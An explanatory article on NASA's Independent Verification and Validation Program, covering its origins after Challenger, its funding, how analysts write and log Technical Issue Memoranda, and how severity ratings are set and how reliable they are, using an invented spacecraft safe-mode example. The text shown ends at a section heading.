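# NASA IV&V issue tracking: severity ratings, project dispositions and closure verification

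## NASA's IV&V Program and the rules behind its issue tracking

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is the checking of software by people outside the organisation that builds it. At NASA, the IV&V Program in Fairmont, West Virginia, does this for the agency's most critical missions, including crewed spacecraft. Its analysts read requirements, designs, code and test plans. When they find a problem, they send the project a written issue, which NASA calls a Technical Issue Memorandum (TIM), and the project has to answer. The project is the mission organisation that develops or buys the software. Two public documents, the technical standard NASA-STD-8739.8B and the directive NPR 7150.2D, set out the duties of both sides.

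NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) describes verification as confirming that "you built it right" and validation as confirming that "you built the right thing". If a requirement states that a spacecraft must switch to its backup computer within five seconds of a fault, analysts verify the software by checking the code and test results to see whether the switch happens in that time. They validate it by asking whether five seconds is soon enough, since the engine may be firing at the time and software that meets the requirement could still lose the mission. Analysts who follow NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the Program's technical procedure, also ask what the software might do that it should not, and how it will respond under adverse conditions.

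### Three kinds of independence

*8.06*, a page of NASA's software engineering handbook, explains that software needs a second check beyond its developers' own testing because a project's testers are still part of the team, and adding more of them does not make the team objective about its work. The page cites the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, where issues were found well into operations although the agency's best engineers had worked on both.

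The NASA standard defines independence in three parts. Technical independence means the analysts take no part in developing the system and form their own understanding of the problem it has to solve. Managerial independence means they belong to a different organisation from the developers and the program managers. They decide which parts of the software to examine, how and when, and they can send findings to program management without the developer's approval. Financial independence means a group independent of the developer controls the IV&V budget. The IV&V team need not control the budget itself, but money must be available for it to finish its analysis.

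Some NASA contracts let the developer choose a third party to perform the IV&V. NASA acknowledges in the handbook that this third party then works under contract to the developer. In these cases, NASA uses a surveillance team to check that the analysis is taking place and that the findings reach the people at NASA who must decide how much risk to accept. This keeps NASA informed but does little for financial independence, because the developer still pays the third party.

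### From the Challenger inquiry to Fairmont

NASA established the Program in response to the 1986 recommendations of the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2014, *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program*). Two years later, the National Research Council reviewed the Shuttle program and learned that the company that had developed the Shuttle's software had also verified and validated it. The Council recommended that NASA assign verification and validation to bodies separate from the Shuttle program and from the NASA centers that developed and operated the vehicle.

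Congress settled the location in an appropriations act for fiscal 1992, which required NASA to give West Virginia University $10 million for an IV&V facility. NASA awarded the grant in January 1992. In July 1993, during construction, the agency signed the first of several agreements to pay the building's running costs, which is the closest thing to a starting date in the Inspector General's history. Construction finished in May 1994. The facility was renamed in 2019 after Katherine Johnson, the NASA mathematician. *Capito Visits NASA IV&V Facility with NASA Administrator* (Office of Senator Shelley Moore Capito, 2026) credits the senator with the renaming.

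The Program reports to the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance at NASA headquarters, and Goddard Space Flight Center provides administrative support. In May 2014, the NASA Office of Inspector General counted 273 people working on IV&V, of whom 224 were contractors. NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* (2026) reports that the agency swore in 49 of the facility's staff as civil servants on 10 August 2026, and lists the Orion capsule, the Human Landing System and the Space Reactor-1 Freedom spacecraft among one engineer's recent work. The ceremony followed a year in which NASA's civil-service workforce shrank by 4,000 people, or nearly 22 percent, according to GAO (2026), Congress's audit office.

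Most of the Program's money comes from an agency-wide account called Safety, Security and Mission Services. The missions under examination do not control that account, so they cannot cut this funding, but the White House can propose cuts. *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut* (Beard, 2025), published in a West Virginia newspaper in July 2025, reported that the President's request for fiscal 2026 would cut the Program's funding to $13.8 million, from $43.3 million in fiscal 2024. Beard's follow-up, *NASA responds to questions about budget cut for Fairmont IV&V facility*, reported that the agency-wide account would supply $9.9 million instead of $39.2 million, and that NASA intended the $9.9 million for software assurance on its Moon and Mars programs. NASA described the cut as part of a consolidation of its technical authority work and would not discuss the effect on staff.

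Congress did not adopt the administration's request for NASA as a whole. In January 2026 it passed a budget of $24.4 billion, close to the existing level (Klotz, 2026, *NASA Wins Bipartisan Support In Fiscal 2026 Congressional Budget*). The agency-wide account received $3.0 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), compared with the $2.1 billion requested in NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). It is unclear how much of that reached Fairmont, because the account pays for much more than IV&V. As of 20 April 2026, NASA had not released its spending plan for the year, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). The request for fiscal 2027 is again 23 percent below what Congress enacted for the agency. NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, visited Fairmont in March 2026 and, according to the senator, conveyed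 a strong commitment to the workforce there. That commitment does not guarantee funding, and the Program's position looks less secure than its standing in the rules would suggest.

### Which missions get IV&V

Section 3.6.2 of NPR 7150.2D requires IV&V for some projects and leaves it optional for the rest. *SWE-141*, NASA's handbook page on the requirement, gives its text and history. IV&V is mandatory for Category 1 projects, which are human spaceflight projects, projects with a life-cycle cost above $1 billion, and projects carrying significant radioactive material. It is also mandatory for Category 2 projects whose payload falls in risk class A or B, the classes with the least tolerance for failure. Category 2 covers projects costing between $250 million and $1 billion, and cheaper projects that NASA gives high priority.

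The head of a mission directorate can also select projects outside those categories for IV&V. The previous revision of the directive gave that power to the Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance. A small mission with unusually risky software now depends on being selected by its own directorate, which also has to consider the mission's budget and schedule.

If the Program cannot afford to take on a project that meets the criteria, the project must either pay for IV&V itself or obtain a waiver. The clearest public figures are for fiscal 2014, when NASA's advisory board for IV&V identified 17 projects and the Program funded 13. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that the President's original budget would have covered only nine, and that Congress added $7.8 million to pay for four more, including the asteroid mission OSIRIS-REx and the Mars lander InSight. The Program did not fund three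 Earth-observing missions and a relay satellite. These figures don't show the current rate, because selection worked differently before a later revision of the directive added the requirement in section 3.6.2.

The auditors put part of the blame on the cost of running a building that NASA did not own and, in their judgement, had no legal obligation to maintain. Over twenty years, NASA had paid $82.8 million to run it, including $993,000 for a new roof. In fiscal 2013, the Program spent $37.5 million, of which $12.3 million went to facilities and program operations.

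The audit's example of a mission that did not receive IV&V is TDRS-K, another relay satellite. NASA identified its software as a candidate in 2009 but could not fund the work. The project instead arranged extra checks by people who had not developed the software, which gave them technical independence but not managerial or financial independence. After launch, the software let noise from a gyro disturb orbit operations, and ground controllers had to send up a software change. The auditors wrote that nobody could be certain IV&V would have caught the fault, but that the Program listed "achieving orbit" as a high-risk capability and could have examined the software that controlled the gyro.

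A single satellite is weak evidence for the value of IV&V. The audit's findings about records are better supported. No rule had required the project to log the missing IV&V as a risk, and the project's risk database also omitted the gyro problem, so later missions with similar software could not learn from it. NASA agreed to make documenting the risk of missing IV&V part of the waiver process. An earlier audit, summarised by SpaceNews, had found a more basic problem. NASA had not given the Fairmont facility a complete list of the software projects to be assessed.

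### Issues, risks and defects

An issue is a problem that IV&V believes already exists in a requirement, design, code, test or document, such as two requirements that give different values for the same timeout. A risk is a problem that may occur later, described by how likely it is and how bad it would be. For example, an analyst records a risk if a late simulator might leave the project without time to test its fault handling, even though no document or code is wrong yet. NASA's procedure has separate guidance documents for writing issues and managing risks.

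Defects that the project finds itself are a third category. When the project's own tester sees the software crash and logs it, the record goes into the project's tracking system and is managed under the project's own process. IV&V may be able to read that system, since access to it is one of the points to consider when planning the work, but IV&V did not raise the problem and does not count it among its issues. A count of IV&V issues therefore does not cover everything wrong with the software. NASA's standard uses the terms more loosely, referring to "defects/issues" found during IV&V analysis as though the words were interchangeable.

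### Who must do what

The IV&V team and the project agree on a plan before the team reports any issues. NASA's standard requires the IV&V Provider (whichever organisation performs the IV&V) to develop an IV&V Project Execution Plan (IPEP) and negotiate it with the project. A safety and mission assurance official must then review the plan and concur. The IPEP records which software behaviours the analysts will examine, with what methods and how much rigour, and which of the standard's IV&V requirements apply in whole, in part or not at all. According to NASA's procedure, it also covers the rules of engagement between IV&V, the project office and the developer, the data they will exchange, and the project milestones the analysis must support.

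Negotiation is in tension with managerial independence, under which the analysts choose what to examine. The argument for it is that a developer's team is orders of magnitude larger than the IV&V team, which therefore can't check everything. Under the standard, both parties should balance the risks against the available resources. The drawback is that a component may have no issues recorded against it only because the plan left it out.

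Four provisions then govern what happens to a finding.

| Provision | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-STD-8739.8B, 4.4.2.12 | IV&V Provider | Identify, analyse, track, communicate and record risks |
| NASA-STD-8739.8B, 4.4.2.14 | IV&V Provider | Track, record and communicate defects, issues and other results |
| NASA-STD-8739.8B, 4.4.2.15 | IV&V Provider | Ensure that the project addresses the defects and issues |
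| NPR 7150.2D, 3.6.5 | Project manager | Respond to the issues and risks that IV&V submits, and track them to closure |

The third row, 4.4.2.15, requires IV&V to ensure that the project acts, even though managerial independence places IV&V outside the project's chain of command. The standard's glossary defines "ensure" as doing a task oneself and "assure" as making certain that others have done it. Read literally, 4.4.2.15 would have the analysts repair the software, which technical independence forbids. The sensible reading is that IV&V must keep checking until the project has dealt with the issue. The standard places no duty on the person who commands the engineers, but Section 3.6.5 does. Neither provision defines an adequate answer, and NASA's procedure leaves closure to "the Mission Project and/or IV&V".

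Both documents date from 2022 and still appear to be in force. NASA approved revision B of the standard on 8 September 2022, and it was still the version attached to the agency's listing for the *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* in June 2026. NASA (2022) put NPR 7150.2D into effect on 8 March 2022. It expires on 8 March 2027, so it is due for renewal or revision soon, and its section numbers may change. The handbook's wording is less reliable. Apparently through an editing error, its copy of the standard's IV&V section describes early feedback as "allowing the IV&V team to modify products", whereas the approved standard has the developer making the changes.

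Anyone can read the standard, the directive, the handbook and a copy of IVV 09-1, but the more detailed instructions are less accessible. NASA keeps the official version of IVV 09-1 on an internal site, and the public copy refers analysts to other documents in the same management system: S3105 on writing issues, IVV 22 on managing risks, IVV 09-4 on running an IV&V project, the template for the IPEP and the Program's Quality Manual. IVV 09-4 takes precedence over IVV 09-1 where they disagree about management and planning, which includes issue tracking. An outsider can therefore establish each party's obligations to the others, but cannot be sure that the Program's daily handling of an issue matches the published procedure at every step.

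## Writing and logging an issue

A TIM can report one or more defects in a development artifact, according to NASA's *IV&V Project Execution Plan*, a handbook page on the plan that IV&V negotiates with each project. Artifacts are products of development work, such as requirements documents, designs, source files and test procedures. An analyst who finds the same mistake in six places can send one TIM instead of six. Analysts also raise problems at routine meetings and in their analysis reports, but each project's plan must separately describe how the team will document, review and track its TIMs to resolution.

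The handbook page refers readers to S3105 for the wording of a TIM but doesn't reproduce its rules. The management procedure, IVV 09-4, is easier to obtain. NASA's public list of the Program's procedures, *IV&V IMS System Level Procedures and Work Instructions*, includes a PDF of version AI from November 2021.

### From a suspicion to a draft

The steps are easiest to follow through an example. The spacecraft, documents and numbers in it are invented. When this spacecraft detects a serious fault, its software enters safe mode: it stops scientific work, turns the solar panels toward the Sun and waits for instructions from the ground. The software works out which way the spacecraft is facing from a star tracker, a camera that recognises patterns of stars. An analyst reading the draft software requirements reaches FSW-412:

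> On entering safe mode, the software shall, within 10 minutes, turn the solar panels to the Sun direction calculated from star-tracker data.

The requirement does not cover stale data, meaning an old measurement that the tracker keeps sending after it can no longer detect the stars. If the spacecraft has turned since that measurement, the calculated direction will be wrong.

The analyst noticed the gap because she was following NASA's procedure, which includes checking how the software would respond under adverse conditions. Suspicions can also come from a heritage review, in which IV&V teams look through the issues, risks and lessons from similar earlier missions. NASA wants this review partly to keep faults in reused software from passing from one project to the next.

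At this stage she has only a suspicion, since another requirement might cover stale data. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (IVV 09-1, 2023) warns analysts that they cannot evaluate requirements in isolation and tells IV&V managers to verify that results are based on evidence. She therefore searches the rest of the document and finds FSW-388, which requires the software to reject any star-tracker data marked as invalid. That would solve the problem if the tracker marked stale data as invalid, but the interface document, which describes the signals the tracker sends, shows that it does not. After losing the stars, the tracker repeats its last measurement with the old time stamp and still marks it as valid.

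Next, she compares the requirements with what the mission needs, because NASA expects analysts to relate what they examine to the system's goals. Here, the higher-level requirement SYS-031 states that the spacecraft must keep its battery charged after any single sensor failure. The software could satisfy both FSW-412 and FSW-388 and still hold the panels away from the Sun until the battery ran down. This is an issue rather than a risk because the requirements are incomplete today, even if the tracker never fails in flight.

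She can now draft the TIM. Here is a vague version beside a good one, both invented.

| Part of the record | Vague version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Safe mode requirement unclear | FSW-412 sets no limit on the age of star-tracker data in safe mode |
| Location | Software requirements | Software Requirements Specification, draft C, section 4.2, FSW-412 |
| Evidence | None | FSW-388 rejects only data marked invalid. Section 3.5 of the tracker interface document, draft B, shows that stale data keeps its "valid" mark |
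| Need not met | None | SYS-031: keep the battery charged after any single sensor failure |
| Consequence | Could cause problems in flight | The software may point the panels away from the Sun, and the battery may run down before the ground can respond |
| What would resolve it | Clarify the requirement | A requirement that sets a maximum age for the data and gives the software's action once the data is older than that |
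| Severity | High | A rating from 1 to 5, with reasons, to add before submission |

The project could answer the vague version by pointing to FSW-388, and IV&V would have trouble explaining why that was inadequate. The good version addresses that reply in advance. It also leaves the maximum age and the choice of backup sensor to the project, because an analyst who designed the remedy would later have to check her own work and would lose some of her technical independence.

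### The fields of a usable record

The record also needs fields for sorting, assigning and tracking the issue. NASA's *Software Non-conformance Levels and Fields* recommends a minimum set for any defect record in the agency. The handbook's page on section 3.6.5, *IV&V Submitted Issues and Risks*, has sample logs with fields that a project can use to track what IV&V sends it. NASA doesn't explain most of the fields, so the purposes below are largely inferences.

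| Field | Listed in | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Issue ID | Sample logs | Lets both sides refer to the same problem in meetings, replies and test reports |
| Date opened | Both | Shows how long the issue has been waiting and how far development had got |
| Description | Both | Tells the project what is wrong and where |
| Severity | Both | Helps the project decide what to deal with first |
| Software component affected | Minimum set | Sends the issue to the right engineers and shows where problems cluster |
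| Defect type | Minimum set | Separates faults in code from faults in requirements or documents |
| Status | Both | Shows whether anyone still has work to do |
| Owner | Sample logs | Names the person or team who must act |
| Response deadline | Sample logs | Shows when a reply is overdue |
| Rationale for disposition | Minimum set | Preserves the project's reasons for fixing, deferring or declining |
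| Closure evidence | Sample logs | Points to the test report or changed document |
| Date closed | Both | Allows people to measure how long resolution took |
| Sign-off by project and IV&V | Sample logs | Shows that both sides agreed to close the record |

Neither list is enough alone. The minimum set has no identifier, and the sample logs omit the affected component and the type of defect. Both lack a field for the version of the document that the analyst read. Without that field, a project could truthfully reply that its current draft does not contain the sentence the issue cites.

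If analysts don't record the type of defect when they log an issue, adding it later is laborious. In *Identification of Security related Bug Reports via Text Mining*, Goseva-Popstojanova and Tyo used reports from two NASA missions to test software that picks out security problems. IV&V analysts on a ground mission had marked 350 of 1,779 reports as security-related. Analysts on a flight mission had not marked theirs, so the researchers classified 383 IV&V reports by hand and judged 157 to be security-related, using a deliberately broad definition.

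The same paper prints fragments of three real entries, without indicating whether IV&V analysts or the developers wrote them. In the first, line 277 of a program uses the result of a method that can return null, meaning no object. In the second, the program opens a data stream on line 603 and closes it on line 613, so an error between those lines would leave the stream open. In the third, a table lists an interface as one-way while a figure shows it as two-way. All three identify where the problem is, and finding the third required only a careful comparison of two parts of a document. The fragments do not include the consequence for the mission, which a severity rating depends on.

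### The Project and Issue Tracking System

Jindal, Malhotra and Jain (2014), in *Analysis of Software Project Reports for Defect Prediction Using KNN*, tested whether software could predict an issue's severity rating from its written summary. They took both from reports in NASA's Project and Issue Tracking System (PITS), and they say the IV&V Program supplied the data for every project in PITS. Their dataset, PITS B, covers more than ten years of issues from robotic satellite missions and a human-rated system, meaning one certified to carry people. It has 987 reports, with none at Severity 1 and 23 at Severity 2. Summaries and ratings alone cannot show how a project responded to an issue or whether it fixed the problem.

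NASA's current issue-tracking instructions in IVV 09-1 do not name a tool, so they do not show whether analysts still use PITS or what replaced it. A change of tool would matter less if every program kept its records the same way. In its guidance on defect records, NASA acknowledges that inconsistent severity definitions and tracking practices have made it harder to compare programs, and it recommends a central repository for defect data.

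### Peer review before the project sees it

Under IVV 09-1, every Severity 1 or 2 issue gets an extra level of internal peer review before submission, which implies that milder issues get some review too. The procedure gives no reason for the rule, but its most likely benefit is catching false alarms. A second analyst might find FSW-388 if the first had missed it, or might know of a backup sensor that makes the consequence less serious.

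A false alarm at this level can waste a good deal of the project's time, because NASA advises even small projects to answer an IV&V issue with a root cause, a plan for resolving it and an assessment of the effect on the schedule. False alarms also damage the analysts' credibility, which they need because they cannot order the project to change anything.

In the flight-mission data, analysts entered 506 reports over four years. Goseva-Popstojanova and Tyo discarded the 24 percent with the status "Withdrawn" or "Not an Issue", which left 383. These counts do not separate the reports by severity or show when analysts withdrew them, so we can't tell how many an extra review would have caught. Analysts may have withdrawn some of them because of such a review.

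The main drawback is delay, which affects the issues the project most needs to hear about. The number of extra reviews is probably small. In PITS B, 23 of the 987 reports, or about 2 percent, had a rating that would require one under today's rule. The team could also mention the problem at a routine meeting during the review.

A more serious weakness is that the rule depends on the analyst's own rating. If she wrongly rates an issue at Severity 3, it skips the extra review that might have corrected the rating. An analyst in a hurry also has a reason to choose 3.

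### Submitting while the draft can still change

After the review, the IV&V team submits the TIM to the project. Its usefulness depends heavily on timing. According to NASA's standard, early feedback allows the developer to modify its products. Changes are easiest before the project baselines a document, which means approving it as the fixed reference for later work.

In the invented example, the requirements are still at draft C. If the TIM arrives now, an engineer can add a maximum data age to FSW-412, and the designers will start from the corrected text. After the baseline, the project would have to make the same edit as a formal change. NASA advises projects to assess how each change would affect the schedule, the cost, the design, the test documents and the traceability matrices, which link each requirement to the design and tests that depend on it. At draft C, little of this material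 exists. A year later, programmers may have written code that relies on the "valid" mark, and testers may have written tests that this code passes. The handbook page calls early resolution significantly more cost-effective but gives no figures for the saving.

Under IVV 09-1, the IV&V team schedules its tasks to support project milestones such as the preliminary design review, and its reports to those reviews must identify any high-severity issues. A Severity 2 issue that is still in peer review on the day of a milestone review may not be reported at the meeting where the project decides whether to proceed.

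Working from drafts also causes problems for the analysts, because the developer may already be rewriting the passage they report. NASA expects analysts to reconsider earlier results when new information arrives. If draft D has the software find the Sun with a separate Sun sensor, the analyst will have to withdraw her TIM even though she was right about draft C. A high share of withdrawn reports can therefore mean either that the analysts were careless or that they reported early enough for the design to change.

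## Rating an issue's severity

Severity is the last field the analyst has to fill in before she submits her TIM on FSW-412. It rates how bad the consequence would be if the project left the issue as it is, from 1 (worst) to 5 (mildest). An issue rated 1 or 2 gets extra peer review and is included in the report to the next milestone review. An issue rated 4 may wait for months.

### The five levels

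NASA recommends an agency-wide severity scale in topic 7.27 of its software engineering handbook, which also lists the minimum fields for a defect record. A defect belongs at a level if it meets any one of that level's criteria.

| Level | Criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Loss of life or injury; loss of a primary essential capability; complete loss of a mission-critical asset; inability to meet the primary criteria for mission success | Loss of vehicle control |
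| 2. Critical | Degradation of an essential capability, primary or backup; damage to a mission asset that affects its performance; an effect on a primary mission objective; a significant reduction in requirements or design margins | Spare processor capacity falls from 20 percent to 5 percent |
| 3. Moderate | A less dependable system; loss of a non-essential capability; an effect on a secondary, optional or extended objective; degradation of an essential capability, or failure to meet an objective, where a workaround exists | Automatic commanding fails and operators have to send commands by hand |
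| 4. Minor | Degradation of a non-essential capability; inconvenience for operators, crew or other staff; software that is harder to maintain or reuse | Parameters for the current mission are fixed in the code |
| 5. Communications or editorial | A defect that affects documentation or clarity | Units are missing |

An essential capability is behaviour that the mission needs for minimum success. On a space telescope, the main instrument would be essential and a higher frame rate on an optional video feed would not.

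Analysts have to rate the consequence rather than the type of mistake. NASA lists unit conversion errors at level 2, but one that sent a spacecraft into a planet's atmosphere would belong at level 1. Level 5 is the easiest to misuse, because early in a project almost everything IV&V examines is a document. The gap in FSW-412 is a missing phrase in a specification, but software built to that specification could drain the battery, and the rating has to reflect that.

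Projects may tailor the definitions as long as they can trace their own levels back to the agency's. The binding rule, section 5.5.2 of NPR 7150.2D, requires each project manager to define clear severity levels but does not specify what those levels must be. *Software Severity Levels*, NASA's handbook page on the rule, first calls for at least four classes: loss of life or vehicle, effects on mission success, visible problems that users can work around, and everything else. Further down, it accepts a minimum of two, major and minor. If a project numbered the four classes in order, its level 4 would include both an awkward display and a typing error, which topic 7.27 puts at different levels.

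The same bug can also deserve different ratings in different systems. NASA warns projects not to assume that the severity in a supplier's list of known bugs still holds once the software is part of a spacecraft.

Software assurance staff, who check that projects follow NASA's software rules, confirm before testing begins that the project has defined its severity levels. IV&V analysts start earlier, with the requirements, so their first TIMs may arrive before the project has a scale. IV&V and the project could avoid a later argument about definitions by agreeing on a scale when they negotiate the IPEP.

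### Earlier scales

The IV&V Program used different severity scales for human-rated and robotic missions when Menzies and Marcus (2008) studied its ratings. NASA wrote topic 7.27 as a single scale for all projects, including ground and simulation software. Anyone using the older data still has to account for the different scales. PITS B includes both kinds of mission, so the same number may have two meanings in one file.

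MIL-STD-498, a US military software standard from the 1990s, had a five-level scale with a similar structure to the current one. Simon Wright reproduced it online in *Priorities to be used for classifying problems* (1999). Level 1 covered problems that could prevent an essential capability or jeopardise safety or security. Level 2 covered harm to an essential capability with no known workaround, and level 3 covered the same harm with a known workaround. Level 4 was for inconvenience and level 5 for any other effect.

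Topic 7.27 focuses more on the mission than the military scale does. Under the military standard, a problem that threatened the project's budget or schedule could be rated 2 even if the software would work perfectly in flight. NASA's criteria do not mention cost or schedule. They add reduced design margins at level 2 and difficulty of maintenance or reuse at level 4, and they limit level 5 to documentation and clarity.

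### Severity, likelihood, priority and repair cost

The military standard called its levels "priorities", and severity is still easy to confuse with priority. Severity depends only on how bad the consequence would be. If a star tracker is likely to lose the stars only once in a ten-year mission, the problem described in FSW-412 is unlikely to occur, but the battery will run down just as completely if it does.

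For each risk, IV&V analysts score likelihood and consequence separately, then read a priority score from a grid called a risk matrix. NASA's *Guidelines for Risk Management* (2017) defines likelihood as the possibility that a consequence will occur, taking account of how often and over what period it could do so. A severe consequence that is very unlikely can therefore rank below a moderate one that is almost certain. Analysts also record the earliest and latest dates on which the risk could become real, known as its sunrise and sunset dates.

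NASA does let likelihood affect severity in some cases, however. Its level 3 examples in topic 7.27 include intermittent failures and functions that stop working only in specific conditions or after multiple failures. The project could use these examples to argue against a high rating for FSW-412. The software points the panels the wrong way only if the spacecraft has entered safe mode and the tracker has lost the stars, so an engineer could call that two failures and propose a 3.

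The analyst can reply that one failure may cause both. If a gyro, which measures rotation, fails and sets the spacecraft spinning, the spin could trigger safe mode and make the tracker lose the stars. SYS-031 covers this case because only one sensor has failed. She should put the sequence in the TIM, because without it the project's lower rating looks reasonable.

Severity also doesn't depend on how much work the repair takes. The repair takes more work once the project has baselined FSW-412, but the severity stays the same. A mild defect can also take a lot of work to fix. Repeated code is an example of a level 4 issue, but removing it from a large program could take weeks.

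NASA's handbook mixes severity with urgency. Its example of severity definitions comes from one NASA organisation and grades change requests from P1 (critical) to P4 (low). The P1 examples include legal mandates, which are a good reason to act quickly but do not indicate what a defect would do in flight. Staff should estimate the effort and cost of a P1 change within a week. The guideline for a P4 estimate is more than six weeks, and P4 work waits until time and budget permit.

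Another NASA scale runs in the opposite direction. Under the reliability practice *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports*, engineers rate from 1 to 4 how well they understand a failure and how much they trust the correction. The best rating, 1, means that they know the cause and have verified an effective fix. A Severity 1 failure can therefore end up with a risk rating of 1, so a table that lists the numbers without naming the scales would mislead readers.

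### How a workaround lowers a rating

NASA defines a workaround as a formally documented procedure to mitigate the impact of a defect. A defect that degrades an essential capability is rated level 3 if it has a workaround and level 2 if it does not.

A workaround can also move a rating by two levels. The military standard kept any problem that could prevent an essential capability at level 1, even if operators knew a workaround. NASA's level 3 includes an inability to accomplish a mission objective where a workaround exists, but it does not mention injury or the loss of the spacecraft. For problems that threaten either of those, a workaround can presumably lower the rating only if it prevents the injury or loss altogether, because the level 1 criterion then no longer applies.

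The level 3 criterion accepts a "known" workaround, but the definition requires a documented one. Under the looser wording, an engineer who thinks the operators could probably reset the star tracker could count that as a workaround, even though nobody has written it down or tried it. The stricter reading is safer because the operators would need the workaround during an emergency.

In the safe-mode example, suppose the spacecraft's battery lasts five hours without sunlight, and the ground can contact the spacecraft only once every eight hours. The software enters safe mode just after a contact, uses stale data and turns the panels away from the Sun. The battery runs out before the next contact, the flight computer loses power, and nobody can control the spacecraft, so the issue is a Severity 1.

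Now suppose the ground has contact every hour, and the operations team has a documented 30-minute procedure for making the software ignore the tracker and find the Sun with a backup sensor. Even if the fault occurs just after a contact, the operators can restore power within about an hour and a half. The mission keeps its essential capability, and the issue is a Severity 3.

FSW-412 has the same wording in both cases, so its rating depends on whether operators can complete a documented procedure before the battery runs out. If the analyst does not know, she should rate the issue at 1 and state what evidence would lower the rating. A 2 is also possible, since NASA lists a failure to perform safing actions at that level. It would fit if there were no workaround but the spacecraft could survive with a damaged battery.

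Working around a defect takes effort even when its severity rating is lower. If a project launches without fixing a defect, NASA recommends an Operations Note that describes the mitigation and its effect on operations. The agency also recommends tracking the number and severity of these notes as a measure of how complex the mission is to operate. Ten Severity 3 defects, each with its own procedure, could overwhelm the operators when other things go wrong.

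### How reliable the ratings are

Severity ratings depend strongly on the engineer's experience and the time spent on each issue, according to Menzies and Marcus. They built a program called SEVERIS to suggest ratings from the text of defect reports, and tested it on data from PITS, the IV&V Program's issue-tracking system. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026), a later study of the same task, summarises the method. SEVERIS selected useful words using TF-IDF and information gain. TF-IDF favours words that are common in one report and rare in the others, while information gain measures how much a word reduces uncertainty about a report's rating. A program called Ripper then learned rules from those words. A rule could be "if the report contains 'typo', rate it 5".

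Menzies and Marcus concluded that SEVERIS was a good predictor. In 2012, Tian, Lo and Sun pointed out in *Information Retrieval Based Nearest Neighbor Classification for Fine-Grained Bug Severity Prediction* that its F-measures ranged from 14 to 86 percent across the severity levels. An F-measure combines precision (the share of the issues the program assigns to a level that belong there) with recall (the share of the issues at that level that it finds). If a program finds half of the Severity 2 issues, but only a quarter of the issues it labels Severity 2 belong there, its F-measure for that level is 33 percent. A score of 14 percent is too low to rely on. The low scores are probably due partly to the rarity of some levels, such as the severe issues in PITS B.

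The SEVERIS results also provide limited evidence about the analysts' accuracy. The researchers used human ratings both to train the program and to score it, so a high score would show that it imitates the analysts well, including any mistakes they make consistently.

A more direct test is whether two people give the same problem the same rating. Public bug trackers allow this test because different users often report the same bug. In *On the unreliability of bug severity data*, Tian, Ali and colleagues (2015) grouped reports that developers in three open-source projects had marked as duplicates of the same bug. If the severity labels in a group differed, they counted every report in it as inconsistent.

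| Project | Duplicate reports | Reports in inconsistent groups | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOffice | 422 | 122 | 28.9% |
| Mozilla | 1,471 | 539 | 36.6% |
| Eclipse | 4,965 | 2,524 | 50.8% |

Two of the researchers read a sample of 437 groups of duplicate reports with inconsistent severity ratings to check whether the reports in each group described the same problem. They found that 95 percent of the groups did. In some cases, the same person had reported a bug twice and given it a different severity each time.

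The method is strict, since one dissenting label makes a whole group inconsistent and a difference of one level counts as much as a difference of four. But the researchers excluded reports labelled "normal", because some users leave that default in place without thinking about it. This makes the method lenient too, since it can't count a disagreement between "normal" and "critical".

Two Mozilla reports, printed side by side by Tian and colleagues, suggest how such disagreements arise. Both concern an email that stops users of the Thunderbird mail program from writing a reply. The first reporter wrote that the compose window was unusable until restart and chose "major", while the second wrote that it was impossible to answer a mail and chose "critical". The first evidently knew that restarting the program would help, and the same kind of fact separates a 3 from a 1 in the safe-mode example.

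These percentages are not estimates for NASA. IV&V analysts probably agree more often, though how much more is unclear, because they have training, written procedures and peer reviewers, whereas anyone can report a bug in Mozilla. Tian, Lo and Sun did not use the NASA data because their method needed duplicate reports, and any other test based on duplicates would have the same problem.

First severity ratings also tend to last. Tian, Ali and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than 90 percent of bug reports kept their original severity until resolution. In their own small survey, 19 of 21 developers said they considered severity when fixing bugs. A careless first rating can therefore affect the order of work for a long time.

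Better software would not solve this by itself, because a model can learn only from the labels people gave it. Tian, Ali and colleagues trained four prediction programs on increasing shares of inconsistent reports, and performance fell as the share rose. The 2026 study tested fine-tuned language models on reports from Eclipse, which had the highest rate of inconsistency of the three projects.

IV&V ratings cluster in the middle of the scale. *Security Vulnerability Profiles of NASA Mission Software* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Tyo and Sizemore, 2017) reports that 72 percent of the issues on one NASA ground mission were rated Severity 3. On a flight mission, 86 percent were rated 3 or 4. Most of the problems may have been moderate, but 3 is also the natural choice for an analyst who is unsure, like "normal" in a public tracker. The data include only closed issues, so any severe problems still open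 are missing.

This clustering makes simple agreement rates misleading. If two analysts each rated 72 percent of issues at 3, purely at random, they would both choose 3 for about 52 percent of the issues (0.72 × 0.72). Tian, Ali and colleagues correct for chance with a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers squared the gap between ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 3 counts four times as much as one between 1 and 2. The IV&V Program could measure the reliability of its own ratings with fairly little effort by having two analysts separately rate a sample of issues and calculating alpha.

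NASA has better evidence about differences between programs. In June 2023, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which does independent technical assessments for the agency, issued its *Software Defect Density Analysis Report*. Defect density is the number of defects divided by the size of the software. NASA lists the report as a reference for topic 7.27, and it probably prompted the agency's complaint about inconsistent severity definitions.

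The two missions that Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues examined show why programs are hard to compare. The ground mission had about 1.3 IV&V issues per thousand lines of code, across 1.36 million lines, and the flight mission had about 0.4 per thousand, across 924,000 lines. This threefold difference may partly reflect what was counted. The researchers removed withdrawn reports from the flight figure but do not mention doing so for the ground mission, and at least 217 of the ground mission's issues concerned its testing system rather than the mission software. Comparing only the severe issues would also require both teams to have meant the same thing by a severity rating of 2.

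### Pressures on the rating and ways to resist them

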